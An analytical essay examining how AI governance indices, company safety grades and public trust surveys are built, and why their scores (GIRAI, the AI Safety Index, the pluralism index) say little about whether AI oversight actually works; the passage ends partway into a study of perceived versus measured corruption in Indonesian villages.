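# Can composite indices and trust surveys tell us whether AI oversight is working?

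## What indices and trust surveys are, and what it means for oversight to work

Governments, researchers and campaign groups publish numbers meant to show how well countries and companies govern artificial intelligence. Many are composite indices, which combine many observations into single scores that their makers often turn into a ranking. Others come from trust surveys, in which pollsters ask a sample of the public how much they trust AI systems, the firms that build them or the authorities that regulate them.

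AI oversight is the set of rules, bodies and practices that governments and developers use to find and limit the risks of AI systems. It includes statutes, the regulators that enforce them, and the tests companies run before releasing a model. People who say that oversight "works" may mean that a rule exists, that somebody applies it, or that applying it reduces harm. A number can support one of these claims and be irrelevant to the other two.

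### Existence, operation and effect

Suppose a parliament passes a law requiring any developer whose AI system causes a death or shuts down a public service to tell the regulator within fifteen days. Anyone can confirm that this reporting duty exists by reading the law. Evidence that a rule exists is public, easy to collect and easy to compare across countries, which largely explains why there is so much of it.

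Evidence that oversight is operating is harder to get. For it to operate, developers have to file the reports, and the regulator has to read them, ask questions, order repairs and penalise firms that kept silent. Much of this is recorded in case files that outsiders never see. Simple counts also mislead, because a year with no reports may mean that there were no incidents or that every company kept quiet.

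Evidence of effect would show that people suffer less harm than they would have without the duty. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so a researcher has to estimate this, for instance by looking at similar countries that lack the duty. The number of recorded incidents can rise even when harm is falling, because companies that obey the duty will at first disclose incidents they used to hide.

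None of these levels guarantees the next. A regulator can ignore a good law, and diligent enforcement doesn't help if the law is useless. Companies can also report incidents voluntarily where no law requires it, and a researcher who only counts laws will miss those reports.

Measuring effects alone would not show whether oversight is working either. Gisselquist (2013), in *Evaluating governance indexes*, reviews a long dispute over whether to measure governance by its inputs, processes or outcomes. One complaint in that literature is that governance measures fail to separate what a government did from background conditions such as poverty. The same problem arises with AI, because a country where hardly anyone uses AI will have few AI incidents whatever its regulator does.

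### How makers build an index

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), the standard manual, defines a composite indicator as individual indicators compiled into a single index on the basis of an underlying model. Each individual indicator is one observable item that stands for part of what the index is meant to measure. Readers tend to overlook the model, which, according to the handbook, is built more by the modeller's craftsmanship than by universally accepted rules.

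The makers of a composite index first define the concept to be measured, then choose indicators and collect data for each. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* warns that defining the concept and the indicators may take up to two thirds of the total time. It suggests having data for at least 65 per cent of the countries on each indicator, and for at least 65 per cent of the indicators in each country. Where a value is missing, the makers either leave the gap or fill it with an estimate (imputation).

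The data arrive in different units, so the makers put them on one common scale. This is normalisation, and the usual method is min-max. If x is a country's raw value, its normalised value is

I = 100 × (x − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value).

The worst performer gets 0 and the best gets 100. If a low raw value is good, the makers reverse the scale. They then give each indicator a weight and combine the results with an aggregation rule. The simplest is a weighted average: score = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + …, where the weights add up to 1. Finally, they sort the scores to get the ranks.

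A hypothetical index of incident reporting might give equal weight to two indicators: the legal deadline for a report and the share of reports that the regulator follows up.

| Country | Deadline (days) | Followed up | Deadline, normalised | Follow-up, normalised | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20% | 100 | 0 | 50 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 70% | 50 | 100 | 75 | 1 |
| C | 30 | 60% | 0 | 80 | 40 | 3 |

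Country A's regulator follows up one report in five, yet it ranks second, ahead of a regulator that follows up three in five. Its strict deadline, which is evidence that oversight exists, makes up for weak operation. Specialists call this compensation, and any simple average allows it. Country A's 0 for follow-up means only that it is the worst of these three countries, and the score would rise if a worse one joined the group.

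Real indices can be just as simple. For the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, policy experts rate countries on twelve metrics. According to Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, a country gets 1 point for a yes, 0.5 for "partly" and 0 for a no, and all metrics count equally, for a maximum of 12 points. A country earns as much for having an independent AI oversight body as for endorsing a set of international resolutions on AI and privacy. Four of the twelve metrics record endorsements of this sort, three concern the implementation of principles that a country has accepted, and none records harm.

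Some index makers publish scores without ranking them. The OECD (2026) has published an index of how its member countries carry out its recommendation on AI, and states that the index is ["not intended as a country ranking"], though readers can sort the scores themselves.

### How pollsters build a trust survey

In a trust survey, a pollster asks a sample of people a question such as "How much do you trust the government to regulate AI?" and offers a fixed scale of answers. The sample is meant to resemble the whole adult population. The pollster then decides which answers count as trust, though headlines rarely mention this step.

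Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people how much they trust the government on AI, using a five-point scale. Eight per cent pick "completely", 27 per cent "somewhat", 30 per cent the neutral middle, and 35 per cent one of the two distrustful answers. The pollster adds the top two groups and reports that 35 per cent trust the government on AI. Someone could make the result look worse by reporting only the 8 per cent, or better by reporting that 65 per cent do not distrust the government. For a simple random sample of this size, the margin of error around 35 per cent is about plus or minus three percentage points. That margin covers only chance variation in who is sampled, not the effects of a leading question or of respondents who have never heard of the regulator.

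Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on a system or institution. Trustworthiness is the competence, honesty and reliability that would justify relying on it. A survey records trust rather than trustworthiness. In the incident example, a respondent may well trust the regulator without knowing whether the reporting law exists or whether officials read the reports.

Indices and surveys also overlap, because index makers use perception-based indicators, which record what people believe rather than what somebody directly observed. Puerta Pereira lists public trust in AI among the measures in the Global AI Index, a country ranking by the news company Tortoise Media. The International Monetary Fund also uses perception surveys in its AI Preparedness Index.

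### Validity and reliability

Reliability is the degree to which repeated scoring, or scoring by other people, gives the same result. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. In Gisselquist's example, prison officials and Red Cross observers might all give the same figure for the number of people a country holds before trial. That figure would be reliable, but it would not be valid for the country if they had all counted only the prisons in the capital. Expert ratings can also be reliable without being valid, since several experts may agree about a country's institutions because they are all using last year's information.

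Zimbabwe's reported literacy rate in 2007 was 91.2 per cent, among the highest in Africa, but the country counted as literate anyone aged 15 or over who had completed at least grade three, so the figure measured schooling. An index of AI oversight built from the number of AI laws would have the same defect, because it would measure legislation rather than whether oversight works.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a measure predicts the outcomes it should. A 2026 score for incident reporting would have some predictive validity if high scorers had fewer repeat incidents in 2027 than low scorers that used as much AI. If both groups had about as many repeat incidents, the score would have none, however carefully its makers had checked their data.

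Checking whether measures of the same thing agree is a rough test of construct validity. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compared five indices of countries' digital and AI capacities and found an average correlation of 0.47, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no linear relation. The Oxford Insights index of government readiness correlated at 0.93 with the IMF index, and Tortoise's ranking correlated at 0.88 with Stanford's "vibrancy" ranking but at 0.05 with the OECD's broader Going Digital measure. Adding two governance indices, one of them the AGILE Index, lowered the average to 0.33. The 2025 edition of the AGILE Index covers 40 countries and uses 43 indicators (*AGILE Index 2025*, 2025).

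Some of this disagreement is harmless, since an index of start-ups and an index of human rights safeguards ought to differ. Gisselquist also cautions against rejecting a new measure because it doesn't match older ones that have weaknesses of their own. The disagreement is harder to excuse among the parts of six indices that all deal with innovation and research, where Levy Yeyati found an average of 0.58. Differences in country coverage and timing may account for some of that gap.

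### Ten questions for a user

Gisselquist, who co-wrote the first editions of a well-known index of African governance, proposes ten questions to ask about any governance score. She calls six of them critical: what exactly the score measures, whether its working definition captures that concept, how good the data are, whether an outsider could replicate the result, how much the result changes under other reasonable choices, and whether users can answer their own question with it.

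She thinks critics spend too much effort on the other four: whether the index captures governance in all its complexity, whether it behaves as theory predicts, how precise its values are, and whether the weights are correct. She argues that theories of governance are too vague to yield correct weights. A user can still demand to see how much the weights affect the results. In the invented index above, giving follow-up 60 per cent of the weight raises country C to 48 and lowers country A to 40, so second place depended on a choice of weights that nobody had defended.

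On precision, she criticizes the margins of error that some index makers publish with their scores. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, probably the best-known scores of this kind, combine many outside sources, and their margins shrink when those sources agree. But some of the sources probably draw on one another, so part of their agreement would be repetition rather than independent confirmation.

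For someone who wants to know whether AI oversight is working, the last of the critical questions should come first, because it rules out many measures at once. An index of readiness to adopt AI, for example, may be excellent but have nothing to do with whether a regulator follows up incident reports. The questions about the concept and the data come next, especially which of the three levels of evidence the indicators belong to.

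The question about theory deserves a higher place than Gisselquist gives it. Her reason for ranking it low is reasonable, because researchers tested governance scores by their link with economic growth although nobody was sure that good governance produces growth. Theories of how oversight reduces AI risk are no better established. But anyone who cites a high score as a sign of lower risk is relying on such a theory, so the theory has to be tested against evidence. If a forecast failed, either the score or the theory could be wrong, and it might take years to find out which.

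### The instruments in use, and who uses them

Puerta Pereira surveyed nine country-level instruments. Four deal mainly with the development and adoption of AI, two with governance and responsibility, and three with both. The two governance instruments are the Center for AI and Digital Policy's ratings and the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026). Other indices rate companies, notably the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which covers developers of the large general models that other products build on. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG run one of the largest surveys on trust in AI.

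| Instrument | Maker | What it rates | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index | Oxford Insights | Readiness of 195 governments to use AI | Statistics, policy documents, other indices |
| AI Preparedness Index | International Monetary Fund | Preparedness of 174 economies | Official statistics, surveys of perceptions |
| OECD.AI Index | OECD | How members carry out its AI recommendation | AI-specific statistics and policy data |
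| Global Index on Responsible AI | Adeleke and colleagues | Responsible AI governance in 135 countries | Public documents that local researchers code, other indices |
| AI and Democratic Values Index | Center for AI and Digital Policy | AI policies of 80 countries (2025 edition) | Experts' answers on 12 metrics |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of nine companies | Public material and a company survey, graded by seven experts |
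| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Stanford CRFM | Openness of 13 companies | Company disclosures on 100 indicators |
| Trust in AI survey | University of Melbourne and KPMG | Public trust in AI across dozens of countries | Questionnaire answers |

The OECD writes for officials who run national AI policy, while the Future of Life Institute wants to put reputational pressure on companies. Journalists help apply that pressure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), for example, reported the institute's July 2026 grades for each company.

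How much governments act on AI scores is less certain. Levy Yeyati writes that governments use the scores to allocate budgets and design strategies, and cites Singapore's decision to place AI policy under the prime minister's office and the United Arab Emirates' recruitment of foreign talent. But the paper gives little evidence that either government acted because of a ranking.

The evidence is firmer for older governance scores. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, included four of the World Bank's six governance indicators in its rules for deciding which countries qualify for its money. Gisselquist documents that three of them made up half of the data points for "ruling justly", one of the agency's core criteria. One of the four, the rule of law indicator, is now also used in the Global Index on Responsible AI.

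## Scoring laws and policies on paper

The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) scores the AI laws, strategies, guidelines and government programmes of 135 countries. Its scoring rules are public, so anyone can calculate how many points a law earns a country and how many the country loses if nobody applies it.

### How a law turns into points

The 2026 edition has 38 indicators. Adeleke and colleagues, who designed the method, arrange 37 of them in a grid of three pillars and five equally weighted dimensions: inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the use of AI in public services. The AI policy pillar carries 60 per cent of the weight. Its 17 indicators cover what a government has written and done about topics such as human oversight, redress and public procurement. Civil society engagement carries 10 per cent, and "enabling conditions"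 carry the remaining 30 per cent. These conditions are 15 measures from other organisations, mostly of general features of the country such as the rule of law, the affordability of mobile devices and the share of electricity from low-carbon sources. The 38th indicator is a penalty for governments that misuse AI themselves.

For each policy indicator, a researcher can record up to two frameworks (laws, policies, strategies or guidelines) and up to three initiatives for each framework. An initiative is any programme, project, institution or activity that the national government designs, funds or orders. Researchers may use only public sources, and several layers of reviewers check their coding. A framework can earn 16 points and the initiatives 6, for a maximum of 22. The table shows example scores for two invented countries, one with a binding law that nobody has acted on and the other with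 a voluntary guideline and three initiatives.

| What earns points | Maximum | Binding law, no action | Guideline, three initiatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of document | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| Applies across sectors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Government consulted stakeholders | 1 | 1 | not scored |
| Provisions for implementation | 1 | 0 | not scored |
| Covers the whole topic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Initiatives (2 points each) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
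| **Total** | **22** | **15** | **15** |

Both countries get 15 points, or 68 on the index's scale of 0 to 100. Each score has some justification, since a binding law gives courts and regulators something to enforce later, and a government that runs programmes under a voluntary guideline is taking some action. But a user who sees only the scores can't tell which country has the unused law.

Provisions for implementation add little to a country's score. A law earns half a point for naming a body to implement it and half a point for requiring monitoring. An initiative of any kind earns 2 points, so one workshop on human oversight adds twice as much as both provisions together. A country with full marks would get about 33 of its 100 points from the types of its documents, 16 from initiatives and fewer than 3 from provisions for implementation.

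Legal force also has little effect on the score. Between two documents of the same type, the binding one earns 1 point more, and a non-binding national strategy is at most 2 points behind a binding law. Yet *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) presents the shortage of binding rules as a central finding. Where developing economies (the "Global South") have a framework on a topic, it is non-binding in 78 per cent of cases, against 42 per cent in developed economies. The score barely reflects this difference, so users who care about it have to look it up in the underlying data.

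The rule also has strange effects. When a researcher records two frameworks for a topic, the country gets the average of their scores, on the assumption that the frameworks complement each other. A country whose law earns the full 16 points would drop to 12.5 if the researcher also recorded a guideline that earned its maximum of 9. The makers halve the points for a framework that covers only the state or only private actors, but not if a second framework exists, however weak.

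A law or policy can earn points before anyone has had time to apply it. The evidence period ran from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025. Peru's official gazette published Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM on 9 September 2025, three weeks before the period ended. Adams and colleagues count it as binding on 13 indicators, more than any other developing country achieved with adopted rules. They also single out a Colombian directive on disclosing government algorithms, dated the last day of the period. Both rules may turn out to be excellent, but at the time of scoring nobody could know anything about them beyond their text.

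One law can also raise many countries' scores at once. Adams and colleagues count 76 cases since the previous edition in 2024 in which a country's rules on a topic became enforceable. The European Union's AI Act accounts for 51 of them, because researchers credited it to each of the 21 member states in the index. But they looked for initiatives country by country, so points for implementation still depend on what each national government does.

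Adeleke and colleagues openly base the weights on the assumption that government policy and regulation are the main driver of responsible AI outcomes. That assumption is a reasonable starting point, but the index contains no data on outcomes to test it against.

### What GIRAI found about practice

The project deserves credit for measuring implementation as well as counting laws. The 2024 edition recorded at most one government action per topic. The 2026 edition raised that limit and added the questions about implementing bodies, plans, budgets and monitoring. The implementation data are probably the most useful part of the project. Researchers found evidence of implementation in 55 per cent of cases where a country has an active framework on a topic, and in 45 per cent of such cases in the Global South.

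That figure depends on what counts as implementation. Adams and colleagues count a gap when researchers find a framework but no corresponding government initiative, so a single initiative closes it. They logged 691 implementation activities in the 104 countries that had at least one active framework. Seventy countries had run training courses or workshops, but only 28 had an independent oversight body, 23 had standards or certification schemes, and 22 had systems for monitoring and evaluation. Adams and colleagues say that training is no substitute for durable institutions.

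The 55 per cent figure counts too much as oversight, because a workshop can satisfy the definition without any regulator checking an AI system. It may also miss activities that qualify, because researchers could count only what they found in public. The data don't show which error is larger.

For judging oversight, the index's findings on single topics are more useful than its average score. More countries have frameworks on transparency (58 per cent) than on any other topic, but researchers found no sign of implementation in 60 per cent of those countries. Of the 55 countries with a framework on children's rights and AI, 27 showed evidence of acting on it. Only 18 per cent of countries require the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems, the lowest figure for any topic. Adams and colleagues built most of their report on counts like these instead of scores, reasoning that readers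 can do more with the number of countries that have a framework than with an average score of 28.

The researchers also looked for governments that had used AI in ways the makers consider an unacceptable risk. They found credible evidence in 35 countries, across seven categories that include biometric surveillance, social scoring and AI weapons. Evidence in one category lowers a country's final score by 4 per cent, in two by 7 per cent, in three by 9 per cent, and in four or more by 10 per cent. The deduction doesn't depend on how widely the government uses a system or how much damage it did.

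China's case shows that this has little effect on the result. Its pillar scores work out at 48.4 and its published score is 43.58, so it received the full 10 per cent reduction. That lowers China seven places, from 35th to 42nd if every other score stays the same, and leaves it well above the global average score of about 35. A government in China's position could regain the lost points by holding one more workshop on each of the 17 policy topics, provided it had recorded fewer than three initiatives on each. Adams and colleagues concede that a country engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well.

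Adeleke and colleagues write that the index "does not directly assess the effectiveness of these measures". It also does not measure what AI systems do to people's rights. At best, the method shows that a government did something about a topic, and nobody checked whether the people most exposed to harm were any safer. The method therefore cannot support the description in the foreword to Adams and colleagues' report, where Vilas Dhar, the president of a foundation that funds work on AI, says the index tests whether promised protections reach those people.

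Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, used a scale with more weight on enforcement to score 21 prominent laws, declarations and company policies against 29 kinds of risk. A document gets 0 for a risk it does not mention, 1 for a mere mention, 2 for specific provisions, and 3 for provisions backed by audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body. Franklin then grouped the risks into eight domains. Only 2 per cent of the resulting scores reached 3, and 58 per cent were 0.

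This is a harsher test than GIRAI's, but it is still a test of wording. Franklin notes that a 3 reflects intent and not efficacy: a law with a penalty clause gets full marks even if no regulator has ever imposed the penalty. Text scoring can also flatter voluntary promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, scored 2.3 on alignment and control, while the EU AI Act scored 1.3. (The numbers need some caution. Franklin also writes that no company document got a 3 on any single risk, and an average of 2.3 would be impossible without one.)

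### When companies don't follow their own policies

Company policies are easier to change than laws, and outsiders have fewer ways to find out whether companies follow them. For its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers evidence on companies' written policies and their conduct, and the two did not match in several places.

Whistleblowing is the clearest case of a gap between written policy and practice. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, although Meta and Google DeepMind had disclosed some details of theirs. Reviewers praised many features of the written rules, such as anonymous reporting channels and explicit coverage of breaches of a company's safety framework. But they judged the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba inconsistent with policy. Meta's policy got reasonable marks for quality,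 but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids the person who signs it to criticise the company. The evidence on Google DeepMind included complaints of retaliation.

Some of this evidence consists of allegations, and it reaches the public unevenly, through lawsuits and the press. Still, reviewers could notice the mismatch only because the institute has separate indicators for the quality of a company's policy and for its record. Meta would have looked much better on the policy indicator alone.

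A closer reading of the policies would have given some warning. They were strongest on how an employee can report a concern and weakest on what the company does next. Even the leading companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating reports and checking that the system works. A scorer can tell without leaked documents that a policy with a hotline but no rules for investigations is weak.

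Another problem is that the companies changed the text of their pledges to pause development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each made some commitment to pause if their systems came too close to certain danger thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four have since weakened or voided that commitment. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements if competitors act differently, and Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments from earlier versions of its framework.

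A score for a pledge therefore applies to only one version of a document. It goes out of date quickly, since a company can replace its framework by publishing a new one, whereas changing a statute takes a legislature. A pause pledge is also unusually hard to check in advance. A regulator's inspections leave a record every year, but a promise to stop at a threshold produces no evidence of how it works in practice until a company reaches that threshold. Until then, reviewers can judge only the text and the company's general reliability, and the retreat from these pledges is a reason to doubt both.

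The weakening did not change the companies' ranking much. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, yet the company still got the best grade for its framework, a B-minus. The grade is defensible because Anthropic's framework remained the most detailed of the nine and other companies had retreated as well. But a reader who saw only the grade would not learn that the framework had lost its central promise.

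### When there is no evidence

All these scores depend on what researchers can find, and often they find nothing. A missing document may mean that a government or company does nothing about a risk, or that it acts but does not publish. The Future of Life Institute admits that it can hardly tell poor transparency from poor practice, since companies control what they disclose. It also has to assume that their official reports are true. It does not score some practices at all, including how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely make this public.

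Its reviewers disagreed about how to interpret missing information. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some saw little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation. All three companies got an F for governance and accountability. Missing information is harder to interpret for Chinese companies, because the law requires them to file information about their algorithms and carry out security assessments, and they have less reason to publish voluntary commitments. The institute therefore gives its reviewers background on Chinese regulation.

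GIRAI treats missing evidence in three ways within a single score. A country gets 0 for a topic if researchers find no policy on it, but it avoids a penalty if they find no report of government misuse. If a statistic for the enabling conditions is missing, GIRAI's makers usually fill the gap with the average of countries from the same region and income group.

The second rule is the most troubling. Researchers documented misuse in Canada, Germany and the Netherlands but none in Turkmenistan. This is poor evidence that Turkmenistan's government uses AI more carefully, because Dutch journalists and campaigners can investigate their government and publish what they learn more freely than those in Turkmenistan can. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but reply that the 35 countries with documented cases are diverse enough to show that collecting such evidence is feasible. That is a reason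 to look for misuse, but it doesn't justify assuming there was none where none was documented.

Filling gaps with regional averages can also produce odd results. Kosovo scores 0 on the AI policy pillar, and 7 of its 15 statistics for enabling conditions were missing. It still gets 18.59 points and ranks ahead of 32 other countries. Nearly all of those points come from enabling conditions, so very little of the score concerns AI, and much of it is an estimate based on Kosovo's neighbours.

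The AI Pluralism Index handles missing evidence more openly. Mushkani (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, set out to score how far the people whom AI affects can shape its objectives, safeguards and use. Each indicator gets a value between 0 and 1, or the label "unknown". Mushkani then calculates three scores from the same data:

- evidence score = sum of known values ÷ number of all indicators
- known-only score = sum of known values ÷ number of known indicators
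- optimistic score = (sum of known values + number of unknowns) ÷ number of all indicators

The evidence score counts every unknown as 0, the optimistic score counts every unknown as 1, and the known-only score leaves unknowns out. Mushkani also reports coverage, the share of indicators with evidence. Suppose a company has ten indicators, and public documents settle four of them, with values of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Its evidence score is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2, its known-only score is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, and its optimistic score is (2 + 6) ÷ 10 = 0.8, with coverage of 40 per cent. The gap between the evidence and optimistic scores always equals the share of unknowns, here 0.6.

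In a pilot, OpenAI came first with a known-only score of 0.32 at about 40 per cent coverage, followed by Anthropic with 0.20 at about 28 per cent. If coverage was roughly even across the index's four pillars, OpenAI's full score could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from about 0.06 to 0.78, so the public evidence was not enough to show which was ahead. Median coverage across the pilot was only about 18 per cent, so a typical organisation's range would span more than four fifths of the scale.

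The choice of formula also affects what companies gain by withholding information. If the company in the example withdrew the document that earned it a 0, its known-only score would rise from 0.5 to 0.67, while its evidence score would stay at 0.2. An index that leaves out unknowns therefore rewards firms for hiding bad news. Mushkani recommends the known-only score with its full range to researchers, and the evidence score to organisations that buy AI systems, which have good reason to make sellers prove their claims.

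The method does not clearly separate "no" from "unknown". The scoring guide for graded indicators assigns 0 when a coder finds no verifiable document, but another careful coder could label the same case "unknown", which would change the known-only score. Mushkani also concedes that a company could publish documents without changing its practice. The index partly guards against this by requiring evidence of use. For example, a public consultation earns credit only if it has completed at least one full cycle from outside input to a recorded decision, which is better evidence of operation than GIRAI's count of initiatives.

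GIRAI could adopt the same approach without collecting any new data. The invented law from the table, for which researchers found no initiatives, would then get a range of 15 to 21 points instead of 15. Users would see from the width of the range that nobody knows what the regulator is doing.

Whether an index should score missing information as 0 depends on what the information is about. A law or a whistleblowing policy has to be known to the people it covers, so if a competent researcher can't find one, it probably doesn't exist or doesn't work, and 0 is fair. Investigations, inspections and security measures are often confidential for good reasons, so a lack of public information is much weaker evidence about them. Scoring missing information as 0 can therefore suit laws but produce badly wrong scores for the regulators who apply them.

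## Relying on the judgement of experts

Public documents rarely show how a company or a regulator applies its rules when doing so hurts its own interests. Some index makers therefore ask experts to judge the documents together with lawsuits, news reports and test results. An expert can spot an empty promise that would earn points on a checklist. But anyone who uses the resulting score has to trust experts whose reasoning they mostly can't see.

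### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute published the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index in July. Its staff chose nine companies, mainly by how their models ranked on a public leaderboard in April. They also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and they kept DeepSeek although it had no model in the top ten at the time.

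The staff then gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. The risk assessment domain, for example, has six indicators, including whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and whether outsiders review those tests. Most of the evidence came from company publications, research papers, the press and safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The staff also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

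Seven outside reviewers received the evidence. Six were academics and the seventh was the president of Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. They graded only the domains close to their own expertise, giving each company one letter grade per domain. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could base a company's grade for current harms on lawsuits over suicides, while another could base it on benchmarks. The institute turned the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

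| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
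| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Reviewers found that even the three leading companies had no explicit strategy for it, and credited them mostly for research and for supporting outside researchers.

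Letter grades make some small differences look large. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute calls the result a C+ in one passage of its report. Even if all seven reviewers graded every domain, one reviewer could probably have closed that gap by raising a single OpenAI grade by a full letter.

Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. xAI has fallen from fourth place to seventh since the previous edition, but the institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, a new reviewer joined the panel, and for the first time xAI did not return the survey. The fall may therefore reflect worse behaviour, less disclosure or a slightly different assessment.

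The institute acknowledges several limits besides its dependence on what companies disclose. Its focus on practices that leave a public record may undervalue a company's safety culture. The current-harms domain relies on benchmarks and documented incidents, so it probably understates harms that are hard to count, such as users' loss of independent thinking. The institute also says that the panellists' backgrounds shape their judgement, and that letting them choose their own weights makes grades less consistent.

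The concern about backgrounds is reasonable. Axios pointed out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panellists share its worries. The indicators also reflect the institute's outlook. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

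A uniformly strict panel would lower everyone's grades without changing the order much, so the ranking is somewhat more trustworthy than the letter grades, and "Anthropic is ahead of Meta" is a safer conclusion than "Anthropic deserves a C+". But strong views about a particular approach can change the order. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify a model. Mistral argues that its customers can add the safety controls they need. Its F grades in five of the six domains also have other causes, including poor benchmark results and the lack of a published safety framework, but a panel more enthusiastic about open models might have graded it higher.

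### What outsiders cannot check

The Future of Life Institute publishes average grades and selected comments, but it keeps individual grades confidential and gives no measure of how far the reviewers agreed. A middling average therefore doesn't show whether the experts agree that a company is mediocre or disagree widely about it. If seven reviewers each give a company a C, worth 2.0, the average is 2.0. It is also 2.0 if three give an A, one gives a C and three give an F.

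Outsiders also don't know how many reviewers graded each domain. An average of seven grades deserves more confidence than an average of two, other things being equal. Confidentiality may well help academics be frank when they grade companies that fund research in their field. But the institute could preserve that confidentiality and still publish the number of reviewers and the spread of grades in each domain.

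The comments are a poor substitute. One reviewer argued at length that companies should not rely mainly on interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings, because detecting a problem does not prevent it. This criticism became one of the report's key findings, and the report similarly recommends that Anthropic take prevention as seriously as detection. The other reviewers may have agreed, but a reader can't tell whether the finding reflects the view of all seven experts or only one.

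More worryingly, reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, whose work for the Pentagon had a reported link to a strike on a school. Yet OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped earlier bans on military use, and xAI had promised to deploy its systems for military purposes without ideological constraints. The reviewers may have considered military use by the other companies without writing it down, or they may have reacted to the company that was in the news.

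### Why experts make the same mistakes

The halo effect is a common error in which a general impression of someone influences judgements about their separate qualities. Edward Thorndike named it in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), after noticing that army officers who rated a man highly for physique also tended to rate him highly for intelligence and character. The ratings were too closely correlated to have been made independently.

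Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the top three places in all six domains of the AI Safety Index. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but these companies are also large, publish a lot and employ many safety researchers, which could explain their lead. The individual grades would help to show which explanation is right. A halo effect would be likely if the same person's grades for a company were much more closely correlated across domains than different people's grades were. Only the institute can run this test, because the grades are confidential.

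Reviewers can also correct a first impression. They judged Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results stronger than expected and gave it the same grade for current harms as Z.ai, well above Meta's. Test results are a useful check here, but the governance and existential safety domains have little comparable evidence.

Averaging removes errors only if they differ from one expert to the next. Let each of n experts make errors with standard deviation σ, and let ρ be the correlation between any two experts' errors. The variance of their average is

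σ² × [1/n + ρ × (1 − 1/n)].

If seven experts are each typically off by one full grade (σ = 1) and their errors are independent (ρ = 0), their average is typically off by 0.38 of a grade. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average is typically off by 0.76, and a panel of a thousand similar experts would still be off by 0.71. Adding experts who read the same newspapers and attend the same conferences therefore helps very little.

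The AI Safety Index's reviewers can share the same errors because they all work from the same grading sheets. If the institute's staff miss an incident or misread a company's report, they can mislead all seven reviewers. The sheets also depend on judgements made inside the companies, so the reviewers are sometimes grading another expert's opinion. For example, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.7 model was not close to replacing its senior researchers, partly because the company official in charge of its safety policy thought so.

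### Perceived and measured corruption in Indonesian villages

Testing how accurate perceptions are requires a separate measure of the truth. In *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (2009), the economist Benjamin Olken compared what villagers believed about corruption in a local road project with his own estimate of how much money had gone missing from it. The data came from a field experiment covering more than 600 villages on the Indonesian island of Java.

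Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained. Survey teams asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken used these figures to work out what each road should have cost, then compared the result with the spending that village officials had reported. Some material disappears even in honest construction, so the team also built short test roads to measure normal losses. On average, about a quarter of the reported spending was missing.

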